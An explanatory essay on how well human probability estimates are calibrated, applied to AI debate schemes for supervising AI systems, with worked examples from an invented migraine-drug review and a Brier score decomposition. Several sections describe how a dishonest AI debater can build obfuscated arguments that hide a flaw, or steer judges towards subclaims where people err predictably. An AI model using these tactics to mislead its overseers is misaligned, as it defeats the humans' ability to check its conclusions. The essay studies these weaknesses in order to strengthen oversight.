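# Calibration of human probability estimates on the subclaims of an argument

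## What calibration means and who the judge is

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person gives to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. A person who gives 80% to each of several hundred statements is well calibrated at that level if about 80% of them are true. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) begins its review of the research in 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, wanted every weather forecast to include a number for how sure the forecaster was. Psychologists later studied calibration in the laboratory, often with general-knowledge quizzes.

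A newer reason to care about calibration comes from AI safety research, where some schemes for supervising AI systems rely on a person to judge small pieces of a long argument. The mathematical guarantees for these schemes assume that the person judges the pieces reliably.

### AI debate

The best known of these schemes is a game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge can also be an AI model weaker than the debaters, called a model judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)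 compares human judges with model judges.

There are two obstacles to having a person read and judge the whole argument. The first is length. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying experts to read an entire contract for each training example is far too expensive. The second obstacle is that people can read everything and still get it wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, and an AI system that learns from human approval on those tasks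 will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Debate handles long arguments by splitting them. One debater breaks the claim into subclaims, smaller statements on which the conclusion depends. The debaters pursue one of these, break it up again, and stop when they reach something a person can judge. If every split halves the argument, ten splits reduce an argument of about a thousand steps to one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over a large software change. The dispute narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library the production system uses and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

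### A drug review in six subclaims

Suppose an AI system has read forty trials of a drug and concludes that the drug prevents migraine attacks. (The drug is invented.) The argument rests on six subclaims:

1. The search found every completed randomised trial of the drug.
2. In trial A, the staff who enrolled patients could not foresee which treatment the next patient would get. Trial researchers call this allocation concealment.
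3. In trial B, too few patients dropped out to change the result.
4. Trial C has no clear methodological flaw.
5. Two-thirds of the sound trials found fewer attacks with the drug than with a placebo.
6. A reduction of one and a half attacks a month is large enough to matter to patients.

The judge sees one of these subclaims, say the fourth, along with the passages from trial C that the debaters consider relevant, and states a probability that it is true. That number is the judge's report. It can differ from the judge's belief, which is the probability the judge privately holds. For example, someone who is 85% sure may say 70% because a confident mistake would be embarrassing. Ground truth is the correct answer to the subclaim, whether or not anyone can find it.

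Many debate protocols require less of the human judge than this. In the version that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarise in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the judge says only whether the final subclaim is true, and one of the AI debaters supplies the probabilities. If the judge only answers yes, nobody can tell whether they were 55% or 95% confident. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves open whether raters state their confidence and asks whether giving more weight to confident answers would improve training.

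### Reports against frequencies

To measure calibration, Lichtenstein and colleagues collect many reports on statements whose truth somebody can establish, sort the reports by value, and work out for each value what share of the statements was true. Here is an invented judge who has assessed 200 subclaims from many different drug reviews:

| Report | Subclaims given this report | Number true | Frequency |
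|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

This judge is calibrated in the middle of the scale and too extreme at both ends. Anyone who knows the table can correct for this by treating the judge's next 90% as closer to 75%.

No such table exists for a single report. If the judge gives 90% to the subclaim about trial C and trial C turns out to be flawed, that doesn't prove the judgement was bad, since one in ten such subclaims should be false. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a judge who gives 0.7 to one proposition that proves false is not discredited, but a judge who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which 25 are true, has plainly gone wrong. They start from the subjective view of probability, on which a probability expresses a person's degree of belief and the world contains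 no "correct" probability to compare it with, only yes-or-no outcomes.

It takes many reports to tell whether a judge is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 90% to ten subclaims, seven or fewer will be true about 7% of the time by chance. With forty subclaims, thirty or fewer will be true only about 0.5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the bottom row of the table. Both figures assume that the subclaims are independent, and subclaims from the same argument often aren't. If the search missed a batch of unpublished trials in which the drug failed, then subclaim 1 is false and subclaim 5 is less likely to be true. Forty reports from forty debates are therefore better evidence of a judge's calibration than forty reports from two.

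A judge's calibration also depends on which subclaims go into the set. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the theory of debate, contrasts the questions people normally meet with those left at the end of a debate between well-trained debaters, which can be very different. A judge who errs on only 1% of ordinary questions about drug trials may err on most of those in a debate, if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%. Good calibration on a quiz, or even on a random sample of trials, is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration in a debate than it seems.

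A judge can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell true subclaims from false ones. If half the subclaims in a set are true, a judge who reports 50% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but the reports don't help anyone decide which are true. Resolution is a separate property that measures how far the reports separate true subclaims from false ones.

### Calibrated to the truth, or to other people's answers

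The last column of the table counts true subclaims. In the theory of debate, the corresponding number is often a count of human answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) use the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater leaves out a study and gives a probability of 3/4 that it has a clear methodological flaw. The other debater objects, and the question goes to human raters. The first debater wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, so the 3/4 is a forecast of what people will say. In the formal model, a human-judgement oracle replaces the raters. It takes a question and returns yes or no, and a stochastic oracle can give different answers to the same question. The right answer to the whole problem is the one the full argument would yield given the oracle's answers. The paper lists as an open problem what happens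 when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

Suppose 100 trials are reviewed, each with the subclaim that it has no clear methodological flaw. The subclaim is true for 70 of them, but human raters accept it for 90. Two judges, Vera and Tom, cannot tell the trials apart, so each gives a single probability for all 100. Vera reports 90%, which matches the raters' acceptance rate but is 20 points above the share of trials for which the subclaim is true. Tom reports 70%, which matches that share but is 20 points below the acceptance rate. A protocol that rewards agreement with the raters will therefore score Vera higher than Tom.

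A gap of that size is realistic. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which 607 of a journal's peer reviewers were given trial reports with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found 2.6 of them on average, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. They therefore detected about 29% of the errors. If 30 of the 100 trials contain one such error each, and the raters catch errors at that rate and never fault a sound trial, they will pass all 70 sound trials and, on average, about 21 of the 30 flawed ones. They will then accept the subclaim for 91% of the trials, although it is true for only 70%. The reviewers in the experiment had no opponent pointing out the flaws, as a debate should provide, so judges in a debate may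 well do better, but it would take an experiment to find out how much.

More raters would make the 90% figure more precise but bring it no closer to 70%, because adding people reduces noise but not systematic error. The post on systematic human errors models a person as a probability distribution over answers, which makes the two easy to separate.

The share of raters who say yes also depends on who the raters are. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared two sets of risk-of-bias ratings for physical therapy trials, one by reviewers for Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, and one by an outside panel. On the overall rating, the two groups agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement came from 45 trials that the Cochrane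 reviewers rated at high risk and the panel rated unclear. Agreement is much higher on some kinds of subclaim. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* found that ratings of the same trial from different reviews agreed 90% of the time on allocation concealment (the topic of subclaim 2), but only 62% of the time on incomplete outcome data (the topic of subclaim 3). For subclaims like the third, a judge who is calibrated to one group of raters may be miscalibrated to another.

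People seem to be more confident in an answer when it is the popular one. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, asked 41 students in Haifa 105 two-choice questions, deliberately including many misleading ones. On the 35 questions that a clear majority got right, mean confidence was within three percentage points of the share of correct answers. On the 13 that a clear majority got wrong, mean confidence was 69.2% but only 22.9% of the answers were correct, and the students were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that this reversal has since appeared in about 20 tasks, and that confidence is a better predictor of whether most other people will choose an answer than of whether the answer is correct. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*,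 explain that people with similar backgrounds draw on a shared pool of cues, and feel sure when most of the cues that come to mind favor the same answer. A judge whose confidence works this way would resemble Vera without trying to, at least on the subclaims that most people get wrong.

Some subclaims may have no ground truth beyond human answers. Whether one and a half fewer attacks a month matters to patients (subclaim 6) depends partly on what people value, and it probably lacks the kind of ground truth that subclaim 2 has. The same difficulty arises with language classifiers. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues against using the majority vote as the correct answer in such cases and compares the classifier's probabilities with the full spread of human judgements. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say the reduction matters. A judge who reports 60% on many subclaims of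 this kind is exactly right when compared with the full spread of answers, but looks 40 points too cautious when compared with the majority vote, which counts each subclaim as a yes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) similarly scores a system against the answer of one annotator drawn at random.

Where a ground truth does exist, the two targets can diverge unnoticed. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues would train a model to predict the human judge and let it decide most debates. Such a model would learn to assign 90% in the example about the trials, and comparing its output with new human verdicts would not reveal the error. Only the truth about the trials would reveal it, and often nobody knows the truth. A reader of the post on systematic errors asked how anyone could verify by experiment that people are wrong on at most a given share of questions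 when many of those questions have no source of correct answers. The reply was that more resources, such as teams of experts with more time, will sometimes produce more accurate answers, and that these give some indication of the error rate, provided one knows which questions the debates will produce. For the drug review, that would mean sampling the subclaims that debaters actually put to judges and paying specialists to check them against the trial records.

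## How debate protocols use probabilities on subclaims

In two protocols from the theory of debate, AI debaters assign probabilities to subclaims, and people answer a yes-or-no question about at most one subclaim per debate. The protocols' guarantees still depend on how accurate those answers are, and for some arguments an error of one percentage point is too large.

### Checking a stated probability against human answers

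Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the older protocol in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. It starts from a plan that both debaters accept, such as the instructions for reviewing forty drug trials. Some steps are mechanical and others need human judgement. One debater, the proponent, claims that the plan leads to a yes with a probability of at least two-thirds. The other, the critic, disputes this. They go through the plan step by step:

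1. The proponent states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number, so neither debater can steer the result.
3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the step counts as a yes, and otherwise as a no. Later steps build on that answer.
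4. The critic can stop the debate at this point by objecting to the stated probability.

If the critic never objects, the last step settles the debate and no human is consulted. If the critic objects, the verifier, a simple program that applies the rules, repeatedly queries human raters about that step. The proponent wins if the share of raters who say yes is close enough to the stated probability. In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the probability represents picking a person at random and asking for their judgement, so the proponent is forecasting human answers, as in the caffeine example.

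How accurate the probabilities on subclaims must be depends on how much the plan magnifies small errors. A plan is K-Lipschitz if replacing the human-judgement oracle with any other oracle changes the probability of a final yes by less than K times the largest difference between the two oracles on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The average changes little if a few answers are slightly off, but a single answer can change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, and in the worst case K grows in proportion to the number of steps.

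The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and allows a gap (the tolerance) of less than 1/(4d) between the stated probability and the raters' share. The verifier collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600 (a sixth of a percentage point), and the verifier needs about 19.9 million answers to settle one objection. For K = 20, it needs about 8 billion. With these settings, the debater on the right side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

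The theorem is meant to show that the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the argument as long as K stays fixed, and its constants weren't tuned for practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend using the different constants in their computer-checked version of the proof. A tighter standard inequality (Hoeffding's) reduces the 19.9 million answers to about 3.3 million. Most of those are needed because the tolerance is so small. By the same inequality, about 920 answers are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 98% confidence.

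### What a single report could save

A single yes-or-no answer gives little information about the share of raters who would accept a subclaim. Suppose that share is 75%. A judge who estimates it directly, and whose estimates are right on average but typically off by five percentage points, provides as much information as 75 separate yes-or-no answers. A judge who could reliably estimate the share to within 1/1200 would replace all 19.9 million yes-or-no answers, but it's doubtful that anyone can. The protocol requires the honest proponent to predict human answers with this precision, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate AI systems' ability to do so.

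The saving requires resolution as well as calibration, because the critic chooses which subclaim to dispute and the reported probability has to be right for that particular one. Vera, the judge from the previous section who gives 90% to all 100 trials, matches the raters' overall acceptance rate exactly. But if the raters all accept one trial and split evenly over another, her estimate is 10 points too low for the first and 40 points too high for the second.

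### Errors that add up, and flaws that nobody can find

K is large for a very common kind of argument, a chain in which every step must hold. If twenty steps are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or 36%. A judge who underestimates each step by five points, at 90%, would put the conclusion at 12%, which is 24 points too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is valid only if the steps are independent. Suppose both debaters know that exactly one of twenty steps is false, but not which one. Each step then has a 95% chance of being true, and a judge who reports 95% for every step is perfectly calibrated, since nineteen of the twenty are true. Multiplying the reports gives 36% for the conclusion, but its actual probability is zero. If each step has a 95% chance of being true and nothing is known about how the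 steps depend on one another, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

Conditional probabilities account for the dependence between steps, which separate estimates leave out. If exactly one of twenty steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the first step has a 19/20 probability of being true. If it is true, the second has a probability of 18/19, and so on down to 1/2 for the nineteenth. If the first nineteen are all true, the last must be false, so its conditional probability is 0, and so is the product of all twenty probabilities.

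A dishonest debater can deliberately make an obfuscated argument, one that the debaters can tell is flawed without being able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in their paper on prover-estimator debate. A debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be beyond them both.

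In simpler forms of recursive debate, the honest opponent has to choose which subclaim to attack. If there are three levels, each with one flawed subclaim among twenty, an opponent who chooses at random reaches the flaw once in 8,000 debates. In the rest, the judge sees a true subclaim and the dishonest debater wins.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. One AI debater, the prover, answers the main question and breaks the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The prover then has to say where those probabilities are wrong. In the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a debate runs as follows:

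1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability for yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small opening reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or declines to bet. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to all the combinations of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination, and a rule fixed in advance, such as "yes if most subclaims are true", turns it into a yes (1) or a no (0) for the current claim.
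4. If the prover bet "too low", it receives that 1 or 0 minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the weight of the round. If it bet "too high", the sign is reversed. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round.
6. After the last split, the prover bets once more, and this time a person supplies the 1 or 0.

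Suppose the estimator gave the current claim 90% and the prover bet "too high". If the estimator's new numbers also imply 90%, the prover wins 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 nine times in ten, for an average of zero. The prover can expect a profit only if the estimator has lowered its estimate between rounds.

The weight of each round is ρ times that of the round before, where ρ measures how strongly errors in subclaims can affect a conclusion. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the weights are:

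| Stage | What decides the payment | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Whether the drawn answer matches the prover's | 1/256 |
| First split | The estimator's probabilities for the subclaims | 1/64 |
| Second split | The estimator's probabilities for the subclaims | 1/16 |
| Third split | The estimator's probabilities for the subclaims | 1/4 |
| Last subclaim | A person's yes or no | 1 |

Human judgement is used only in the bottom row, which has by far the largest weight. The person sees evidence from a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate, so the prover can't tailor it to the dispute. In the version that Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised in June 2025, the judge also had to decide in every round whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims were consistent with its earlier probability for the claim. That would require a person to combine several conditional probabilities,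 which the random draw and the fixed rule now do mechanically.

When an obfuscated argument has twenty subclaims, the estimator can assign a 95% probability to each being true and zero probability to all of them being true. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so its expected profit is zero whichever subclaim it bets on and whichever way it bets.

The estimator has to be calibrated on every group of subclaims the prover can pick out. If it assigned 95% to each subclaim in such a group and only 75% of them were true, the prover could profit by betting that each probability was too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and needs computing power comparable to the prover's. Their proof constructs it by finding a bet that would make money, adjusting the probabilities to remove the profit, and repeating until no profitable bet is left. Nobody can run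 this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also grows with the cube of the number of true-false combinations. Twenty subclaims have about a million combinations, so the result is useful only when each split produces a few subclaims.

### Stability

The estimator could deny a true conclusion while understating each subclaim's probability so slightly that no single bet would earn an honest prover much. The protocol can guarantee the honest prover a reward only if the argument is stable. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever every subclaim's probability is within some small amount e of its correct value (0 or 1), the conclusion's probability is within ρ × e of its correct value, however the errors are related.

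This definition corrects the first version of the paper, which limited changes in conditional probabilities and had an error in its main theorem. The revision limits changes in marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim by itself. The chain with one hidden flaw shows the difference. If all twenty steps are true and the estimator pretends that one is false, each marginal probability changes by only 0.05, but the last conditional probability drops from 1 to 0. A limit on conditional probabilities would rule out this deception by definition, but the new limit doesn't.

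Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, calculate ρ for a majority vote in which two-thirds of the trials support the conclusion. When twenty of thirty trials favour a drug, at least five of those twenty must be wrong for the majority to disappear. Overturning the conclusion for certain therefore takes an average error of at least 5/20, or 25 percentage points, on the favourable trials. An error of five points on each can move the conclusion's probability by at most 20 points, four times as much, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 trials support the conclusion, one mistake overturns it and ρ is 50. For a chain of twenty steps, ρ is 20, and an error of five points on each step can take the conclusion from certain to impossible.

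The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/160,000 for chains of twenty steps. Beth Barnes, who had encountered obfuscated arguments in her experiments with human debaters, commented on this work in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. She observed that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised definition includes such arguments, but the reward is so small that it would hardly affect training. Barnes also thought that the protocol didn't solve the examples first used to describe the problem.

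It is an open question how many true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent pieces of evidence will produce a stable argument, but they ask whether a judge given three pieces could tell if they are independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### When the final answer is slightly biased

The guarantee of 1/256 assumes that the person at the end is always right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't work out what happens when that person is sometimes wrong. The figures below extend their proof for the honest prover and do not appear in their paper.

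In that proof, the honest prover always bets towards the truth and picks the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest off. An estimator that misstates the opening probability by an amount e immediately takes e/256 from the prover, but loses at least e/64 in later rounds. So the estimator does best by being honest, which leaves the prover with 1/256.

The judge might instead give a probability rather than a yes or no, and give 0.99 for final subclaims that are certainly true. An honest estimator has put the subclaim at 1, and the prover has bet that this is too low. The prover loses 0.01 on this bet, which has a weight of 1 in the last row of the table, so its total is 0.004 − 0.01, a loss of about 0.006. A prover that gave the wrong answer at the start and then declined every bet would do better, because it would get zero from the same estimator. A judge who answers yes or no but wrongly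 rejects 1% of true subclaims has the same effect on average.

This can happen even when the judge is perfectly calibrated. If a judge assigns 99% to each of a hundred final subclaims and ninety-nine of them are true, the judge is perfectly calibrated, but an honest prover still loses 0.01 on each of the ninety-nine.

A prover that foresees the bias can decline to bet, but declining only the last bet doesn't help, because the estimator can then put each of the final subclaims at 0.99 without being caught. With ρ = 4, this can lower the claim above them by 0.04, and the prover, having bet on that claim in a round with a weight of 1/4, loses 0.01 there instead. The prover does better to decline in every round in which the estimator's error is too small to be worth a bet. For a bias b, its guaranteed reward is then (1 − b × ρ^d) / ρ^(d+1), or about 0.0014 for b = 0.01. This is only 36% of the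 original guarantee, and the prover has no safe way to profit if the estimator puts a true main claim at 36%. The guarantee falls to zero at a bias of 1/64, or 1.6 percentage points. With chains of twenty steps, it would fall to zero at 1/8,000.

Random errors of the same size would do much less damage, because they cancel out over many debates.

### Steiner's objection

Charlie Steiner raised a more general form of this problem in the same discussion. Suppose people always rate claims with a positive tone as probable and claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover can exploit this bias because it writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue. The estimator could report the biased answer it expects from the human, but human answers may be inconsistent. A judge might give 90% to "trial C is sound" and 20% to "trial C is flawed", and no coherent pair of probabilities matches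 both. The prover can then catch the estimator either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting itself.

Irving's reply divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether people would reach safe results, even with small disturbances, if they judged every subclaim in the argument instead of following one branch. The second is whether training by debate produces something close to that enormous procedure. Systematic bias can make the full procedure unsafe before the rules of the debate matter. Irving called this a big issue and hoped that better protocols could withstand some kinds of bias. His reply concedes most of Steiner's point that prover-estimator debate has no defence of its own against a judge who is wrong in a predictable direction.

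*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sketches one such protocol. The debater attacking the argument may overwrite the human answers to a small share of all possible questions, say 1%. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the defending debater can win only with an argument that survives any set of wrong answers of that size. A list of the overwritten questions would be too long to write down, so a frozen copy of the attacking debater decides whether to overwrite each answer as the question comes up.

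A commenter on the post doubted that many arguments would survive this, because all the questions on a single topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions, and the attacker could overwrite all of them. The six subclaims about the migraine drug would easily fit within 1% of all questions about clinical trials. The post's author suggested setting the share of questions the attacker can overwrite by trial and error, raising it until debate stops being useful for the task and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this wasn't an amazing option. A share chosen this way reflects how much error debate can contain and remain useful, and it could still be lower than the share of questions that people get wrong.

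### A protocol without an estimator

Li and colleagues remove the estimator's probabilities. The prover splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. The opponent checks that ρ for this split is below an agreed limit, and if it isn't, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the final subclaim.

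In the majority example, a prover that lies about the conclusion must be lying about at least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable, so a random draw from those studies finds a lie at least one time in four. The chance of finding a lie in all three rounds is at least 1/64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times will very likely expose the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn about a subclaim is to get a person's answer or a model's prediction of that answer.

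Here the person never has to state a probability, but small error rates still matter. The peer reviewers in the previous section caught about 29% of planted errors. If judges of the final subclaim did no better, a lying prover's chance of being caught in one debate would fall from 1/64 to about 1/220. An honest prover loses a debate only when the judge rejects a true subclaim. If judges rejected more than about 1 in 220 of the honest prover's true subclaims, and the lying prover kept its own true subclaims uncontroversial, the honest prover would lose more often than the liar.

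## Measuring calibration separately from resolution

Even small error rates make the debate protocols fail, and the remedy depends on the kind of error. A judge might give 95% to claims that usually have an 85% chance of being true, or might be unable to tell sound trials from flawed ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these two errors within the most widely used measure of probability forecasts.

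### The Brier score and its three parts

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. It is the average, over all the subclaims, of the squared difference between the judge's reported probability and the truth, coded as 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives 100% to every true subclaim and 0% to every false one scores 0, a judge who does the reverse scores 1, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe, so the Brier score can also serve as an incentive for honest reporting.

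Murphy's own derivation was lengthy, but Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, need only a few lines. Take all the subclaims that received the same report p, and let f be the share of them that are true. Each true one adds (1 − p)² and each false one adds p², so the average for the group is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The judge could have avoided the first part, (p − f)², by reporting f instead of p. The second part, f(1 − f), is the variance of the outcomes within the group, and it stays the same no matter what single number the judge gives.

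Now let m be the share of true subclaims in the whole set. The total variance of the outcomes is m(1 − m), and it is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them, a rule that *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) applies to the same problem. The average of f(1 − f) is therefore m(1 − m) minus the average of (f − m)². With every average taken over all the subclaims,

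Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − m)² + m(1 − m).

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the resolution. The third is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which depends on the subclaims and not on the judge.

Suppose two judges assess the same 100 subclaims, of which 60 are true. Judge A says 60% every time. Judge B says 95% for 60 subclaims, of which 51 are true, and 20% for the other 40, of which 9 are true.

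| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.85)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.225)² = 0.00625 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.225 − 0.60)² = 0.09375 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.1525 |

B is worse calibrated than A but far more useful. A's reports don't help pick out the true subclaims, while 85% of the subclaims B favours are true. Forecasts are useful by the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) if their resolution is larger than their calibration error, and B's resolution is fifteen times its calibration error.

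Siegert points out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same numbers can be read as differences between scores. Replacing B's 95% with 85% and B's 20% with 22.5% lowers the score from 0.1525 to 0.14625, and this drop of 0.00625 is the calibration error. The resolution is the difference between 0.14625 and 0.24, the score anyone could get by always giving the overall frequency.

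Siegert thinks the overall frequency is often too easy a benchmark. His example uses a related score for summer temperature forecasts in Europe. The resolution fell by almost half when he compared the forecasts with a prediction from the previous summer's temperature instead of the long-run record. For drug reviews, a harder benchmark would be the share of subclaims of each kind that are true. If nearly all subclaims about dropouts are true and few about flaws are, a judge can get some resolution by learning that pattern, without reading any trials.

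Brier scores from different sets of subclaims aren't comparable. If 95 out of 100 subclaims are true, a judge who says 95% every time scores 0.0475, much better than B, without knowing anything about any particular subclaim. Resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. That forecaster also has a calibration error of 1. The high resolution makes some sense, because anyone who knew about the problem could reverse the answers and get perfect forecasts.

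### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

A calibration curve plots the frequency f against the report p. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The judge in the first section who assessed 200 subclaims has a curve flatter than the diagonal, which is how over-extremity usually looks.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average absolute gap between p and f. It is 0.065 for that judge, 0.07 for Judge B and 0 for Judge A. ECE is easier to interpret than Murphy's term because it doesn't square the gaps. An ECE of 0.07 means that B's reports are on average seven percentage points away from the matching frequencies.

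Chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated judge a positive ECE, so the ECE by itself doesn't show whether a judge is miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge assesses 100 independent subclaims and assigns probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% to twenty subclaims each. The measured ECE will average about 0.07, the same as B's. With 2,000 subclaims, it would average about 0.016. B's errors are unlikely to be due to chance, however, because B's 95% group is large and its gap is wide. If each of those sixty subclaims had a 95% chance of being true, 51 or fewer would be true only about 0.3% of the time.

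When reports take many different values, an evaluator also has to sort them into bins, such as 80% to 100%, and compare each bin's average report with its share of true subclaims. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a judge gives 80% to fifty subclaims, of which 45 are true, and 96% to another fifty, of which 43 are true. Each report is ten points off, but the bin looks perfectly calibrated because its average report and its share of true subclaims are both 88%.

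Narrower bins hide less but contain fewer subclaims, so chance affects each bin more. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyses this trade-off for continuous predictions and recommends the finest bins that still leave enough statistical power. If every subclaim has its own bin, every f is 0 or 1, so any judge appears to have perfect resolution and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error.

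Rounding also complicates binning, because people favour multiples of five and ten, which often fall exactly on the boundary between two bins. Hegeman and colleagues computed their measures twice, once with boundary values in the lower bin and once in the upper, and averaged the results. Language models round too. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave mostly values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that its ECE changed by up to about 13% between ten bins and twenty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) sets the number of bins from the data, adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. For human judges, it's probably simpler to offer eleven answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and do without bins.

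### Which measures can be estimated, and which guide decisions

There is also a theoretical reason to restrict the answers. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue that a calibration measure should be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it. They also want it to be actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees that people who rely on the reports make nearly the best decisions the reports allow.

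Expected calibration error (ECE) is actionable, meaning that it limits the extra loss from taking reports at face value when making decisions. Suppose someone accepts every subclaim with a report of at least 75%, and loses 0.75 points for accepting a false one and 0.25 for rejecting a true one. Their average loss is at most the ECE above the lowest they could achieve using the same reports. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE when the reports vary continuously. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a procedure that guarantees low ECE for every kind of data must usually produce reports with a limited number of distinct values.

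A different measure, the distance from calibration, is the smallest average change to the reports that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is testable but not actionable. To adapt an example from Rossellini and colleagues, suppose 75 of 100 subclaims are true, and a judge gives 74% to all the true ones and 76% to all the false ones. Moving every report to 75% would make this judge perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a reader who accepts everything above 75% will accept all the false subclaims and none of the true ones. The judge's ECE, which is 0.385, does reflect this problem.

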